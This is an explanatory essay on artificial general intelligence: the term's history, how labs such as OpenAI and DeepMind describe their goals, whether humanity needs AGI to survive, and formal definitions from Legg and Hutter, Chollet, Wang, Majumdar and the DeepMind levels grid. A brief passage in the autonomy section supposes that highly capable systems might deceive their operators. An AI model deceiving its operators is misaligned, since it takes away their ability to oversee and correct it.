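# Artificial general intelligence as the goal of AI labs: what it means and whether humanity needs it to survive

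## What is AGI, and which companies have made it their goal?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do a very wide range of mental tasks about as well as people can, or better. Several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, say their purpose is to build it, and some of their leaders argue that humanity needs AI this powerful to get through dangers such as disease and climate change. There is no agreed definition of AGI. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives a common one in *AGI*, describing a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human ability across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. People now disagree about whether AGI is still hypothetical. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a model named Astra in September 2026 and suggested that AGI had arrived with it or was close, as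 Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026).

### Narrow AI and general AI

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could not have played draughts or read a newspaper report of the match. Deep Blue was narrow AI. Its engineers built it for one kind of task, and it was useless for any other. General AI would have the kind of range that people have. Someone who plays chess far worse than Deep Blue can also learn to catch a ball, do maths and sell hot cakes, to use the writer Benjamin Todd's examples from *Do we already have AGI?*

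The range of tasks a system can do is separate from how well it does them. Musser points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Both range and ability come in degrees, so there is no technical threshold at which a system becomes general enough to count as AGI.

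Most people who define AGI put the line at the human level. Todd's reason is practical. AI with a narrower range than a person's is a tool that makes workers more productive, but AI that could do almost everything a person can do would be more like extra workers. It could also do AI research, which might speed up everything else. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". The two views are compatible. Nobody has shown that human ability marks a natural boundary among possible minds, but a machine that could take over most of the work people do now would matter regardless.

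### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" seems to be in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud (1997) wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He argued that molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence could each set off an arms race too fast for diplomacy to control. He used the term for systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence or planning a battle.

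Gubrud was alarmed because human limits had always slowed weapons work. During the Cold War, he wrote, weapons workers got tired, made mistakes and went home to rest, however much they feared the enemy. A machine with the same abilities would not tire, and its owners could copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling. He concluded that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it.

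The paper did little to popularize the term. The people who did popularize it came up with it independently and learned of Gubrud's use only some years later. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on approaches to AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. He knew their working title, "Real AI", would annoy people, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the other suggestions less. He dates the book to 2005, while Todd dates the term's introduction to about 2007.

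The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for roughly the same idea. Goertzel thought it needlessly insulted the builders of machines like Deep Blue by implying that their work was "weak". Philosophers were also already using the phrase as John Searle's name for the thesis that a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel acknowledged that his own term had weaknesses too, saying that no real intelligence will ever be totally general and that nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence means.

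The people who used the name were a small and unfashionable group. AI had gone through one of its periodic slumps in the 1990s, and Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked then of building "real thinking machines" was considered "a nutcase". Legg went on to co-found DeepMind in 2010, taking the term from an edited book into a company.

### Neighbouring terms

Four other expressions turn up in the same discussions, sometimes as synonyms for AGI, though they mean different things.

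- Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, or in the words of the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".
- Powerful AI is the phrase that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers for AI that surpasses top experts in most fields and works autonomously; Todd cites his image of "a country of geniuses in a datacentre".
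- Transformative AI, as Holden Karnofsky defined it, is AI capable of causing social and economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and Todd observes that such a system need not be very general.
- High-level (or human-level) machine intelligence is a term from surveys of AI researchers, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give its meaning as machines that outperform humans at every task.

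The last of these sounds modest but sets a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. Small differences in definition can change forecasts by decades. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116. Sarma and colleagues think definitions account for only part of the disagreement about AGI, since people who share a definition and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

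AGI and superintelligence have been the hardest pair of terms to keep distinct. Goertzel and his colleagues expected AGI to lead to superintelligence but used separate names for them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now talk of AGI mean what he would call superintelligence. The distinction matters for any claim about survival, because a machine roughly as able as a good scientist and a machine far more able than any scientist would differ in what they could cure and how hard they would be to control.

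### What the companies say they are building

Demis Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London and summed up their aim as solving intelligence. Google bought the company in 2014, and in November 2026 Google DeepMind still described itself on its home page as "committed to solving intelligence", under the headline "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis writes that he has spent his whole life working on AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. He thinks it is probably a few years away.

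In September 2026, Google launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum where researchers from Google, DeepMind and elsewhere can discuss AGI, according to *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026). Its launch essay repeats Hassabis's demanding definition. The institute's leaders, including Hassabis and Legg, say its essays express their authors' opinions and are not official company positions, according to Infobae's *Google lanza el Instituto DeepMind para debatir sobre el futuro* (2026). So two of DeepMind's founders back the definition, but it is not formal Google policy.

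OpenAI has tied itself to the term more closely than any other lab. In its 2018 Charter, the company gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It said it would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. It also made the unusual promise to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger for this would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

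OpenAI has kept the core of that mission but changed its wording. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Simon Willison (2026) traced the wording through the company's tax filings and found that in 2024 OpenAI cut a longer statement to one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, removing every mention of safety. Gioino (2026), writing in Fortune, connected the removal with OpenAI's restructuring into a for-profit company and reported concern that safety would now count for less. However, OpenAI's *About* page still referred to building "safe and beneficial AGI" in June 2026.

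OpenAI's definition of AGI has varied more than its mission. On the same page, OpenAI explains AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a phrase it had used in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. In the description attached to its home page in October 2026, OpenAI calls AGI "a system that can solve human-level problems". These two definitions differ from each other and from the Charter's. A system might solve many human-level problems without outperforming people at most jobs. It might also be smarter than people in some general sense but still need constant supervision, in which case it would not qualify as AGI under the Charter.

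The other large labs have used various terms for their goals. Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, has described its mission as helping the world safely make the transition to transformative AI, without naming AGI as a goal. Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023 with the aim of understanding the universe. METR nonetheless lists xAI among the companies that have stated an intention to build AGI, based on a news report about Musk's plans. It also lists the Chinese company DeepSeek.

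Some companies have moved on to superintelligence, which was Safe Superintelligence's goal from the start. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company with two partners in June 2024, and they announced that a safe superintelligence would be its only product. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that Meta meant to build general intelligence. By the summer of 2025 he had gathered the company's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs and was promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI, formed a superintelligence team there in November 2025 and called its aim "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays under human control and works for people.

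AGI remains OpenAI's official purpose, but its leaders increasingly argue about what comes after it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. Altman published a new set of principles in April 2026, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, judged that the company had become less concerned with AGI than it was almost a decade earlier. Yet in June OpenAI (2026) opened its public policy agenda with its AGI mission, and in October the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that governs the business, stated its own mission in the same words. By November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were arguing in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

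### Survival, and two claims about it

METR notes that leading AI academics and executives signed a statement, published by the Center for AI Safety in 2023, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Any discussion of AGI and human survival therefore has to consider AGI as both a possible protection and a possible cause of extinction.

Extinction risk is the probability that every human dies within a stated period. The period matters because a one in a hundred chance per year is a much higher risk than a one in a hundred chance per century. Existential risk is the probability of extinction, or of a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. A war that killed half of humanity would be neither an extinction nor an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. If they could never rebuild, it would be an existential catastrophe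 but not an extinction. The same is true of a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of every important decision to machines. Existential risk is therefore at least as high as extinction risk over any given period, and it is misleading to quote a figure for one as if it were the other.

"Humanity needs AGI to survive" can also mean two things. Strict necessity is the claim that humanity will almost certainly not survive without AGI. Net benefit to survival is the weaker claim that humanity is more likely to survive with AGI than without it. In symbols, for a fixed period:

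- Strict necessity: P(survival without AGI) ≈ 0
- Net benefit: P(survival with AGI) > P(survival without AGI)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 95% chance of surviving the next century without AGI and a 97% chance with it. Strict necessity is then false and net benefit is true. If the chance with AGI were instead 90%, because AGI brings new dangers, both claims would be false. Strict necessity could even be true while net benefit was false, for example if humanity had a 1% chance without AGI and a 0.5% chance with it. Humanity would then almost certainly die out either way, and building AGI would slightly lower its chance of survival.

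The claim that humanity strictly needs AGI to survive and the claim that AGI would be a net benefit require different evidence. One credible route to survival without AGI is enough to refute the first, without estimating how dangerous AGI is. Showing a net benefit requires weighing the good AGI might do, such as curing diseases, against what it might destroy.

The comparison also depends on which systems count as AGI. A world without AGI would still have narrow AI systems that predict protein structures or help to design drugs, so an advocate can credit AGI only with the protection it would add to what those systems provide.

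## Can general intelligence be defined without reference to humans?

Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with people, but people differ in schooling and culture, and the same person can be very good at one task and bad at another. A definition that did not refer to people would avoid this problem. It could also rank machines that work in unfamiliar ways or are far more capable than any person.

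Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, worked on such a definition with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started with ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and looked for what they had in common. They summarized this by saying that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then turned that definition into a formula.

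### Building the formula

An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on. The environment sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps the coins. The environment is the coins and the payout rule. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, but an intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess. Rewards replace instructions because an agent may not understand language, which is also why people train dogs with treats.

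An agent's score in one environment is the total reward it can expect to earn there. The formula covers only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1. A computer must also be able to simulate the environments, though they may involve chance. Infinitely many environments qualify, including coin tossing, chess and, as far as anyone knows, the physical universe.

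Infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, because any equal weight above zero would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, which they justify by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. A more complicated rule, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, produces the same four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, and a measure that favours simple environments likewise rewards agents for trying simple patterns first.

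To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, because a very short program can print zeros in a loop. A record of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has no such short cut, and the shortest program for it will be about as long as the record itself. The complexity of an environment is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes how it behaves. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The whole formula is then:

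Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, K(μ) is the environment's complexity and V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect there. Σ is the sum over all permitted environments, and the total, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. An environment with an enormously complicated structure would still be very easy if it gave the full reward whatever the agent did.

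Deep Blue, the chess computer, gets a very low total because chess is complex enough to have a small weight and Deep Blue earns little reward in any other environment. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would score higher, since it could learn simple regularities in almost any environment. The highest possible total belongs to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score. Because much of the human brain deals with input from the human senses, they wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

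### How a change of reference machine can reverse the order

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more precisely on the idealised computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. To see why this matters, suppose there are only three environments: a coin game, a maze and a card game. A specialist earns the full reward in the coin game and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist earns 0.6 in each of the three.

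| Environment | Complexity and weight on machine A | Complexity and weight on machine B | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 2 (1/4) | 4 (1/16) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 4 (1/16) | 2 (1/4) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Card game | 8 (1/256) | 8 (1/256) | 0 | 0.6 |

On machine A, the specialist's total is 1 × 1/4, or 0.25. The generalist's is 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/256), or about 0.19, so the specialist counts as more intelligent. Machine B has a short built-in command for mazes but needs a longer program for coins, which swaps the complexities of those two tasks. The specialist's total falls to 0.0625 and the generalist's stays at about 0.19, so the generalist now counts as more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

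Legg and Hutter knew about the problem, and pointed out that any reference machine can imitate any other by using a translating program, so switching machines increases any complexity by at most the translator's length. A hundred extra bits hardly matter for a very long string, but when every bit halves a weight, a translator of only ten bits could change a weight by a factor of up to 1,024. They also suggested limiting the choice to simple reference machines, and expected that switching between these would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. But they admitted that nobody had found an elegant solution.

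Eight years later, Hutter conceded much more. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that an unlucky choice of reference machine can make even AIXI misbehave drastically. It concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", although the 2007 paper had listed objectivity among the measure's merits.

The formula still gives a definite ranking once someone chooses a reference machine, but that choice is a convention. Some comparisons do not depend on it. If one agent earns at least as much reward as another in every environment, and more in some, it will have the higher total on any reference machine. The order can reverse only when each agent does better than the other in some environments, which is usually true of an AI system and a person.

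The preference for simplicity is open to objection even when the machine is fixed. In the example, the card game is a third of all the environments but adds only about 0.002 to the generalist's total. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the same point about the full formula, in which almost all environments have a complexity above 100 but an agent's total depends almost entirely on the others. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. That rejection seems right for most practical purposes. An agent that does not know which environment it is in may have good reason to try simple guesses first, but somebody choosing a machine to help run a hospital has no reason to care more about noughts and crosses than about nursing just because a shorter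 program can describe the game.

Another objection is that nobody can calculate the total. To find the shortest program for something, one would have to rule out every shorter one, but some of those run forever and no general method can identify which. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition is not a test. They noted that mathematicians have a precise definition of a random sequence, although no set of tests can prove that a given sequence meets it. A tester could run an agent in a large sample of simulated environments, using a measure of complexity that also counts running time and is therefore computable. This is a fair answer to the charge that the definition is meaningless, but it does not provide a working test. Legg and Veness acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that building one was not straightforward.

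Some abilities also fit the framework poorly. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) observes that a program that generates pictures has no obvious environment or reward. Ng instead defines intelligence, also without reference to humans, as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more that a chosen set of judges cannot tell from the originals. This definition covers generating pictures, but also much else, and Ng accepts that a species producing offspring is expressing intelligence. The result also depends on who or what does the judging, so here too somebody has to make a choice that the definition leaves open.

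### Why high skill proves little

A machine could do well in many environments without having worked out much for itself, since its builders might have programmed in the answers or trained it on nearly every situation it would meet. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes both as ways to "buy" skill. OpenAI trained its program Five on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2, and Five beat top human players. But it could play only a restricted version, with 16 characters instead of more than 100, and within days of Five's release, non-champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

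The limiting case is a program that stores a huge number of situations with the right response to each, and responds to any new situation as it would to the most similar one it has stored. Given unlimited data, it could master any video game without becoming better prepared for anything else.

People find high skill impressive because in a person it is good evidence of a more general ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. A chess program's skill doesn't support the same inference, because if engineers wrote the program, the skill came from their intelligence.

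Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. A fair comparison must account for what each system knew at the start (its priors), how much it practised (its experience) and how far the new situations differ from the ones it practised on. Suppose two programs with the same starting knowledge learn an unfamiliar card game. One wins 70% of its games after ten rounds of practice, and the other wins 80% after ten thousand. The second program plays better, but the first learned far more efficiently and so is more intelligent by this definition.

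His formal version separates the learner from what it has learned. An intelligent system produces a "skill program" for a task, and the tester then runs that program on new situations without further help from the system. When a neural network learns a game, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program.

In 2019 Chollet thought that deep learning, the technique behind OpenAI Five and most AI since, could handle only situations close to its training data. He allowed that later systems might generalise better, but said that high scores alone could not show it. AI systems have changed enormously, but his argument about scores does not depend on how good they were in 2019.

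Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence has to refer to humans. Part of his case rests on the no free lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats any other when performance is averaged equally over every possible problem. Legg and Hutter had replied that the theorem does not apply to their formula, because it does not treat all problems equally. Chollet grants that the problems found in our universe are a special selection too, but he thinks human intelligence covers only a small part of that selection, much as human bodies cope with mountains and lakes but not with the surface of Venus. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than a very simple rule of thumb. Most people can fit shapes together in two dimensions, and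 some can in three, but practically nobody can in four.

If human intelligence is specialised in this way, there is no universal ability for AI researchers to copy, so they have to say which range of tasks a machine should cover. Chollet picks the human range because it is the only one people can currently assess meaningfully, and he calls a human frame of reference "necessary". He built a benchmark on this basis, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Its puzzles avoid language and learned symbols, and assume only what people seem to know from birth about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. People now cite its successors in arguments about whether AGI has arrived.

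His reasons show that a tester must choose a range of tasks, and that the human range is convenient and of obvious interest, but not that it is "necessary". A biologist could apply the same definition to the tasks an octopus faces.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts learning efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole notion reduces to it. Ng treats the quality of a system's results and the speed at which it learned to produce them as separate dimensions, so a highly intelligent system can be a slow learner. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition.

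Whether skill or learning efficiency matters more depends on the problem. A machine that cured a known disease would be just as valuable if its training had been very inefficient. But in a pandemic caused by an unfamiliar virus, there might be very little data to train on, so fast learning would matter a great deal.

### Adapting with limited resources

Legg and Hutter put no limit on the time or memory an agent may use, but the AI researcher Pei Wang made such limits part of his definition. In the 1995 wording that Legg and Hutter quote, intelligence is the ability of an information-processing agent to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Like their definition, Wang's doesn't mention humans, but it applies to very different systems. AIXI would not count as intelligent under Wang's definition, because it has unlimited computing power.

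Legg and Hutter considered resource limits either superfluous or wrong as part of a definition. If every possible machine has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter also argued that people don't usually judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. A rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because it had a smaller brain. They agreed that efficiency was an important aim for AI research. Under their formula, a machine that learns quickly from little data can also score higher, because a slow learner can miss out on rewards.

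The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter say that if such a machine really could succeed in a huge range of environments, they would not care how it did so. On Wang's definition it seems to lack intelligence, since it only retrieves what somebody else has stored. Chollet's reasoning leads to the same conclusion and gives the credit to whoever filled in the table. These views differ on whether intelligence lies in what a system can do or in how it comes to be able to do it. The difference would have no practical effect if the table were complete, but any table that people could actually build would have gaps, and the machine would have no response when it reached one.

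Wang's sentence alone is not enough to rank two adaptive systems. One would also have to specify what they must adapt to and how much each kind of success counts.

### Is generality relative to a choice of tasks?

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies a family of tasks, how likely each task is to come up, how performance is scored, and the limits on resources such as computing power, time and data.

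He then sets nine requirements for AGI. Five are core: breadth, adaptation to new tasks, transfer of learning between tasks, the ability to combine skills, and robustness to small changes. The other four are autonomy, effective use of tools, well-calibrated confidence, and respect for constraints. Most have a pass mark and a tolerated failure rate. Breadth, for example, might require a system to score at least 0.8 on 95% of tasks drawn at random. The full set is demanding enough that any habitually overconfident person would fail it.

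Majumdar's theorems support much weaker conclusions than the ones he draws from this. He concludes, for example, that tiny changes in the distribution can destroy a system's status as AGI and that no computable procedure can reliably certify that status.

To prove that the verdict can change with the distribution, he takes one task the agent does well and one it does badly. He compares a distribution containing only the good task with one containing only the bad task, and sets the pass marks between the agent's two scores. The agent passes the first test and fails the second, but a single task is a strange test of generality. The proof does not show that two sensible distributions, such as the jobs people do in France and the jobs people do in Japan, would give different verdicts.

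The claim about tiny changes is false for any system with a margin of safety. Suppose a system can fail on up to 5% of tasks and still count as broad, and it fails on 1%. It would exceed the limit only if more than 4% of the total weight moved from tasks it can do to tasks it cannot. Majumdar's theorem covers only shifts larger than the tolerated failure rate, but he writes in his abstract that "arbitrarily small" shifts can be enough, which is true only of a system already at the limit.

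His argument against universal robustness has a similar flaw. He assumes that some change to the tasks makes performance noticeably worse on some of them, and concludes that the system fails the robustness requirement. This follows only if the requirement allows no failures. If it allows failures on 5% of tasks, a change that damages performance on 1% of them is acceptable.

Another theorem is that a system's lowest average score, over all possible distributions of a finite set of tasks, equals its score on its worst task. This is correct, because the average is lowest when the distribution consists only of that task. Majumdar infers that no standard of competence can hold across every distribution, but this does not follow, because a system that passed every task in the set would pass under any distribution.

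The argument against certification relies on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. Under the theorem, no general procedure can take any program's code and always decide correctly whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. The theorem covers programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's agents have fixed budgets, so they have to stop. If the list of tasks is finite and each task also stops, a tester could in principle run an agent on every task and check the results. An infinite family of tasks might still make exact certification impossible, but Majumdar would need a different proof to show that.

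Testers can also learn a good deal without certainty. Suppose each task gives a clear pass or fail, and a tester draws 100 tasks at random from the stated distribution. A system that fails more than 5% of the tasks in that distribution has less than a 1% chance of passing all 100. The tester cannot use this result to vouch for the system on another, unspecified distribution.

Majumdar's initial claim still holds. A system's average score or failure rate depends on which tasks count and how much. This is also true of Legg and Hutter's formula, whose weights over environments depend on the choice of reference machine. The dependence causes no problem when a system is good at nearly everything on anyone's list, or when it can only play chess. It matters for systems with uneven abilities, which may pass on one reasonable list and fail on another.

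Majumdar also calls AGI timelines a "category error", because there is no single threshold for a system to cross. That is too strong, since a forecaster can name the tasks and pass marks and then predict a date. He rejects "human-level intelligence" as a definition as well, because people differ and there is no agreed list of human tasks. This objection is sound against a vague comparison with "a human", but much weaker against a test that specifies which people, which tasks and how much time they have.

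## How do definitions that compare machines with human minds work?

To compare a machine with people, someone has to choose the people, the tasks and the level of performance that counts as a match. Google DeepMind researchers, Shane Legg among them, made an early attempt in 2023. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them:

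- Judge what a system can do, and ignore how it does it. It doesn't have to be conscious or think as people do.
- Require performance as well as generality. A system that attempts everything but often gets it wrong falls short.
- Require cognitive tasks but not physical ones. The cognitive tasks should include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
- Count potential. A system that could do a job qualifies even if the law or its owners keep it from doing so.
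- Test systems on tasks that people value in real life, even if these are harder to score than an ordinary benchmark.
- Mark out stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finishing line.

### The grid of levels

Morris and colleagues put the stages into a grid, with rows for levels of performance and separate columns for narrow and general systems. Its examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
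|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None yet |
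| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet |

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, though it can do better on some. In 2023, ChatGPT was already Competent at writing short essays, but it was still Emerging overall because it was much weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy. Morris and colleagues think that most earlier definitions of AGI correspond to Competent AGI, while the one in OpenAI's Charter is closer to Exceptional AGI.

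The word "skilled" makes the percentiles more demanding than they look, because a system is compared on each task only with adults who have the relevant skill. Its English prose, for example, is compared only with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. If one adult in ten can play the piano, the median pianist plays better than about 95% of all adults. Nobody has time to reach the median of skilled adults in most areas of human skill, which include medicine, Portuguese, contract law and several hundred others. Competent AGI would therefore have a wider range of skills than any person has ever had.

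The grid is not yet a test, because Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list and what share of them a system must pass. They define the levels by performance on "most" tasks, but later expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%. A system that was Competent at 60% of tasks would meet the definition but fall short of that later expectation. They also want testers to keep adding tasks, since nobody could list everything a general intelligence can do. Showing that a system has not reached a level is easier, because a tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the system cannot.

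*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) grades definitions of AGI on how well they could settle a dispute. It rates the levels well for treating generality explicitly, but objects that the framework has no fixed procedure for revising them or choosing the benchmarks, and that these decisions remain tied to the institution that wrote it. This objection is serious because that institution is also trying to build AGI.

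### Autonomy as a separate scale

OpenAI's Charter includes high autonomy in its definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from 0, where people do everything without AI, to 5, where AI acts by itself. At level 1, AI is a tool for routine parts of a task that a person controls, such as checking the grammar of a letter. At level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work, but only when someone asks. At level 3 it is an equal collaborator. At level 4 the AI leads, and a person offers guidance or does some subtasks.

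More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still choose a lower level. A hospital could use an Expert AGI only as a consultant. Someone learning to drive might need a car with no automation, however good self-driving cars become.

The two scales together help in thinking about danger. Morris and colleagues expect most of the concern about existential risk to arise at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels of general AI, where a system might be able to deceive its operators. At the lower levels, they expect the risks to come mainly from what people do with AI. "AGI" covers all these levels, so a claim that AGI would save or endanger humanity is hard to assess unless its author specifies the level.

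### Is two columns enough?

The grid has six rows but only two columns, so ChatGPT in 2023 shares a column with a future system that could do every mental task people do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the grid a valuable starting point but argue that generality comes in degrees and is not a binary property. Besides a zero level for systems that can do nothing, they propose five steps:

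1. The system masters one task, such as a single game.
2. It masters a group of closely related tasks, such as board games.
3. It works across several domains that call on different abilities, for example language, logic and creativity.
4. It works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
5. It can do every human cognitive task in every domain.

They place AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, on the first step and ChatGPT-3.5 on the third. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes a smaller change to the grid by adding a "Broad" column for systems that handle complex tasks in several domains.

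The criticism applies to the columns more than to the idea behind them. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen standard, and that range can be wider or narrower. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the range in more detail, but whether a system has reached their fourth step depends on how one counts domains, and law could be one domain or twenty. Their steps also have no percentiles, so "successfully operate" could mean passable or excellent work.

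A tester could avoid both problems by reporting the share of tasks a system can do at each level of performance. In a hypothetical case, a system might be at least Competent on 90% of the tasks, at least Expert on 60% and Superhuman on 15%. Readers would learn more from these figures than from a single cell or step, although someone would still have to choose the tasks.

### Scoring ten abilities

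*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The abilities it tests are based on more than a century of psychologists' work on how to measure human ability. It scores systems from 0% to 100%, with 100% meaning AGI.

Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. The theory's main method is factor analysis, in which researchers give many people many different tests and look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at one vocabulary test are usually good at another, and at general knowledge too, the researchers infer a broad ability that helps with all of them. CHC theory arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as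 reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory, at least implicitly.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapt this into ten broad abilities, each worth ten points. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
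| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The points for each ability are divided among narrower abilities. Reading and writing, for instance, has one point for recognising letters and words and three each for comprehension, writing and English usage. Long-term memory storage includes recalling the plot of a film the user showed the system last weekend, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard colleagues agreed earlier in the week. Neither model scored any points for this. Under memory retrieval, both produced ideas and names quickly, but they scored none of the four points for accuracy because they so often made things up.

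Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks without tying the score to a fixed set of questions, so a company cannot reach 100% by training its model on the answers. Anyone can test a model and assign points, but two careful graders might arrive at different totals.

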